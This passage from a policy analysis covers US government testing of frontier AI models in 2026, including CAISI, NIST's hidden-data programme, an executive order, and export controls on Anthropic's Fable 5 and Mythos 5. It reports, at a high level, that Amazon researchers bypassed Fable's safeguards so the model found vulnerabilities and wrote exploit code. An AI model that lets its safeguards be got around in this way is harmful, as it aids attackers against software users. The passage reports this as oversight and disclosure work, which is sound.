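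Congress has given the centre little money for this. The last budget allocated CAISI $10 million, out of $55 million for NIST's AI research and $1.85 billion for NIST as a whole, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a request to the House appropriations committee for full funding. CAISI's allocation is roughly a tenth of the UK AISI's yearly budget. If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, the $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power.

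The White House seems to agree that this is too little. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). The think tank CNAS (2025) had warned that technical expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies while the government tried to catch up.

AI companies now supply some of the resources that the centre's budget doesn't cover. Anthropic has promised to provide computing power for government tests and to have staff work alongside the evaluators, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington while CAISI tested one of its models. This help is useful because the people who built a new model know it best. But the centre is less independent than its public funding suggests if it needs a company's computers to test that company's model.

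### The agreements of spring 2026

In spring 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow it to evaluate the companies' models before release and do research with them on AI security. Officials from across the government can take part through a task force at CAISI, and some tests take place in classified settings, according to Cybersecurity Dive. NIST also expects the exchange of information to lead to "voluntary product improvements", which means that each company decides whether to fix the problems that testers find.

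Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation* describes the company's agreement in more detail. Microsoft and NIST will develop methods for provoking unexpected behaviour and misuse, and will share datasets and testing procedures. Microsoft argues that it cannot test for national security risks alone because governments hold some of the necessary expertise. For example, a company's testers may not know whether a model's plan for attacking a power grid would work, but an intelligence agency might.

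The hospital would want to know how many weeks CAISI gets with a model and what it may publish afterwards. NIST's short notice on the agreements covers neither point. Devin Lynch, a former official in the White House cyber office, wrote that CAISI must also define and publish "what it's testing for, not just who it's testing with". Unless it does, even an announcement that a model had passed would mean little to a buyer. NIST later removed its press release on the agreements from its website.

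OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements of this kind with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024. In its notice on the new agreements, NIST said it had renegotiated the earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan, but did not specify which terms had changed.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

Like the UK AISI, CAISI needs no company's consent to test open-weight models, so it can publish more freely about them. In April 2026 it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026). The evaluators used nine benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with a common scoring method) in five areas. They combined the scores into one measure of capability and compared it with other models' scores.

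DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, according to Digital Today. GPT-5 was released in August 2025 and the DeepSeek model in April 2026, so CAISI put the lag at about eight months. V4 Pro was still the most capable Chinese model that CAISI had tested, about 200 points ahead of Kimi K2.5. It did best in mathematics, software engineering and natural science, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

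The single figure depends on the choice of benchmarks. The UK AISI compared hacking skills alone and put DeepSeek V4 Pro only four to seven months behind. Both results can be right, since a model may be closer to the leaders in one skill than in another. CAISI also belongs to a department that promotes American exports, and a finding that Chinese models are behind serves that department's interests. This does not justify rejecting the result, but it makes it more important for other laboratories to repeat the tests, which they can do because the model is public.

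A capability score does not show whether a hospital's chatbot is secure, but some of CAISI's current work is closer to a buyer's needs. NIST reports that CAISI has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, evaluate AI during procurement. CAISI also worked with the UK AISI on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking capabilities. According to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the model's maker released it on July 16, 2026, and planned to make it downloadable by July 27. No government could have recalled the model after that date, so a warning would have been useful for less than two weeks.

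### Testing models on hidden data

Another part of NIST, its Technology Test and Evaluation Division, runs the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE) programme, which NIST announced on July 27, 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, developers can submit models, and NIST tests them on data that the developers cannot access.

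Hidden data matter because developers train large models on much of what is publicly available, often including the questions and answers of well-known benchmarks. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a certain kind of problem. If a quarter of the test questions were in its training data and it has memorised their answers, it will get all of those right and 60% of the rest, for a score of 70%. The extra ten points will disappear when a hospital gives the model new cases. The same leakage inflated the scores of the model used to detect pneumonia in X-rays.

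Researchers and other specialists can give NIST a dataset with a task, and NIST then tells them how leading models perform on it. Developers can submit a model and learn how it compares with competing systems on the same data. NIST began with models that process both images and text, and with three subjects: quantum science, genomics and the use of video for public safety. It plans to expand in four phases and accepts only a few outside models and tasks in the first.

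Video for public safety is the closest match to the hospital's door camera. Because the test recordings are hidden, a camera manufacturer could not prepare for them as it could for a public collection of faces. However, the tests measure performance on the task, not resistance to attack. NIST warns that results on a few datasets may not predict performance elsewhere, and that publishing a score does not mean the government endorses the product.

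Keeping the data hidden will take continuing effort. If NIST queries a model that runs on the developer's own servers, the developer could in principle record the questions. A developer that submits many versions and gets detailed scores each time can also learn what raises its scores without seeing the questions. NIST could limit both problems by replacing some of the data regularly.

### The order of June 2

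AITE measures how well a model works. The government became much more interested in how well models could hack after Anthropic held back Mythos in April 2026. On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). The order gave several agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with AI developers.

Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides when a model's hacking capabilities make it a "covered frontier model". The tests and the threshold are classified. A developer can ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Tech Policy Press reported that an earlier draft of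 the order allowed 90 days.

The order does not mention CAISI. It gives the commerce secretary, acting through the director of NIST, only a consulting role, alongside others whom the responsible agencies must consult. CAISI, which Lutnick had made industry's main contact, therefore had no guaranteed role in the most important tests.

Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This limits only how officials may read that one section, and another section preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws. The Department of Commerce used one of those powers, export control, ten days later.

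### Nineteen days without Fable

On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. On June 12 the Department of Commerce applied export controls to both and barred foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The ban included Anthropic's foreign employees, according to DW.

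Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). As a result, the order aimed at foreigners also left American hospitals without the models.

A report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable's safeguards, led to the export controls. With their method, the model found several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. How serious this was is disputed. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that the workaround gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

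If Anthropic's comparison is right, withdrawing Fable took almost no capability away from attackers, since they could have used an older model. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models it used, so anyone with the Amazon report could check the claim.

Anthropic trained an additional filter that blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change and, according to Anthropic's summary, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If the earlier safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed the model withdrawn.

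On June 26 the Commerce Department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again but kept its restrictions on Fable (Fortune, 2026). The department lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned worldwide on July 1.

Anthropic drew the lesson that governments and developers need a common scale for such findings. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it is drafting one that scores a method of bypassing safeguards on four points:

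- how much it adds to what attackers can already do with other tools
- how many different kinds of attack it makes possible
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily somebody else could find it

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon method would score low on the first point. A scale written by developers may well be lenient, but the government acted in June without a published scale.

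### GPT-5.6 and its first customers

When OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6, two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to begin with a small set of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. Axios' source said officials intervened because the model's abilities were similar to those of Mythos.

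The limited release began on June 26 with about 20 companies. The government had approved their participation, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI wrote more mildly that it had "shared" their participation with the government. It also argued that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from defenders and from partners abroad.

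CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI made the model generally available on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official rejected the description and said that "no such permission is required or granted". The official added that the June 2 order bars mandatory licensing, but this claim overstates what Section 3(c) does.

### A framework that few may read

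The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. On August 4, officials went through it with invited companies. These included Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia, according to the AI Now Institute. The White House decided not to publish the framework.

According to leaked details reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. During the review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment and logs who uses it. Officials from several agencies take part and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. This makes the test more informative about the final product, but leaves the developer less time to fix any problems the testers find.

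The framework excludes open models, so it does not cover the Chinese models that anyone can download. A source told Axios that the framework relies on companies wanting to be in the US government's "good graces", and that China does not care about this (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)).

The table shows who tested what in 2026, as far as is publicly known.

| Subject | Tester | What followed |
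|---|---|---|
| Capabilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | A public evaluation |
| Fable 5's original safeguards | Amazon's researchers | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Fable 5's old and new safeguards | CAISI | Anthropic's summary of the result; Commerce lifted the controls |
| GPT-5.6 before general release | CAISI | General release on July 9 |
| Models for images and text, on hidden data | NIST's Technology Test and Evaluation Division | Scores that developers can compare |
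| Hacking skills of closed frontier models | Several agencies, with the NSA setting the threshold | Classified assessments |

The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and then sued (Allen (2026), *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government released 132 pages, which the AI critic Gary Marcus said disclosed the framework only "very partly" (Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*). Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework's text, the terms on which companies join a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, the names of the trusted partners, and the legal basis.

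On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The framework itself is a seven-page document dated July 31. The government withheld it under the exemptions for classified information, information that other laws protect, and privileged internal communications.

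NIST keeps the test questions secret in AITE for good reasons, and perhaps the exact threshold should be secret too, because an enemy could learn from it what the NSA fears. These reasons don't explain why the public may not know which officials decide, how long they have to decide and how a company can object. Companies that did not attend the meetings cannot prepare for rules they haven't seen.

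### Whether this amounts to licensing

In *The Many Open Questions*, published in the legal publication Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". He asks which models it covers, who has the framework, and whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question had become a practical one in September, when the White House interrupted the UK AISI's early access to new models.

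Conner, who works for the left-leaning Center for American Progress, had made the full argument in its paper *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He concedes that no single step creates a licence, but argues that the government now influences what standards a model must meet, who may use it first and when the public gets it, which are the decisions a licensing authority makes. OpenAI agreed to the request about GPT-5.6 two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Conner thinks a programme is not really voluntary if companies that refuse can expect punishment.

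Critics elsewhere on the political spectrum reached the same conclusion. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, describes a "de facto involuntary" system of approval. In *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that the GPT-5.6 case showed the government had begun a policy for the whole industry rather than singling out Anthropic.

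The White House can point to the order's disclaimer and to OpenAI's legal right to refuse. Just Security adds that the president could not have created a compulsory permit by order alone, and that courts would quickly have stopped an attempt without a basis in statute. Court review is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because courts have nothing to review when a company complies with an informal request. Export controls do have a basis in statute, but whether letting somebody abroad use a model over the internet counts as an export is disputed. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) reports this doubt, citing an analysis by the law professor Alan Rozenshtein.

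"Licensing" fairly describes what happened in June and early July. It less clearly describes the period since, because the framework's terms are secret and the two best-documented cases predate the framework. In some ways companies would be better off under a real licensing system, where applicants can normally read the criteria and appeal against a refusal. Anthropic received an order that took effect immediately.

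Conner would keep the power to restrict a dangerous model, but he wants Congress to grant it for limited periods, with compulsory disclosure and access to the courts. He fears that a president could otherwise favour a political ally or a company in which the president's family has invested. His example is a government that secretly names one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the other party's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if the rules were secret. Anthropic likewise asks for rules in law that apply equally to all frontier developers.

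### What users could rely on

In 2026, the Amazon researchers' finding led the government to make Fable 5 unavailable for 19 days. A hospital whose patient chatbot ran on Fable 5 would have had to switch models or close the service, although nobody had found a fault in the chatbot. But American testing may also have helped such a hospital. CAISI tested Fable 5 before its return and GPT-5.6 before its general release, which may have made both models safer to use.

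Users abroad have less protection than American ones, and more testing in Zug or London would not change this. The order of June 2 directs officials to help critical infrastructure get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, but not foreign institutions such as a hospital in Zurich. When Commerce first relaxed the controls on Mythos 5, Anthropic restored access to the model for some American organisations, while its international partners had to wait for further talks with the government. It is also unclear whether any foreign government can become a trusted partner.

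The withdrawal could also discourage people from looking for flaws. Amazon sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service, and a report by its researchers contributed to the loss of a product that its customers used. The next company to find a weakness may prefer to tell only the developer. That might be enough for a minor flaw, but the government should also hear about serious ones. Companies are more likely to report those to the government if they know in advance what kind of finding leads to a withdrawal.

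A hospital that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the US government decides, but the model is somewhat less capable and the hospital has to maintain the safeguards itself. A hospital that prefers a closed American model can reduce the risk of losing access by keeping a second model ready, from another supplier or on its own computers. It would have to test the chatbot with both models.
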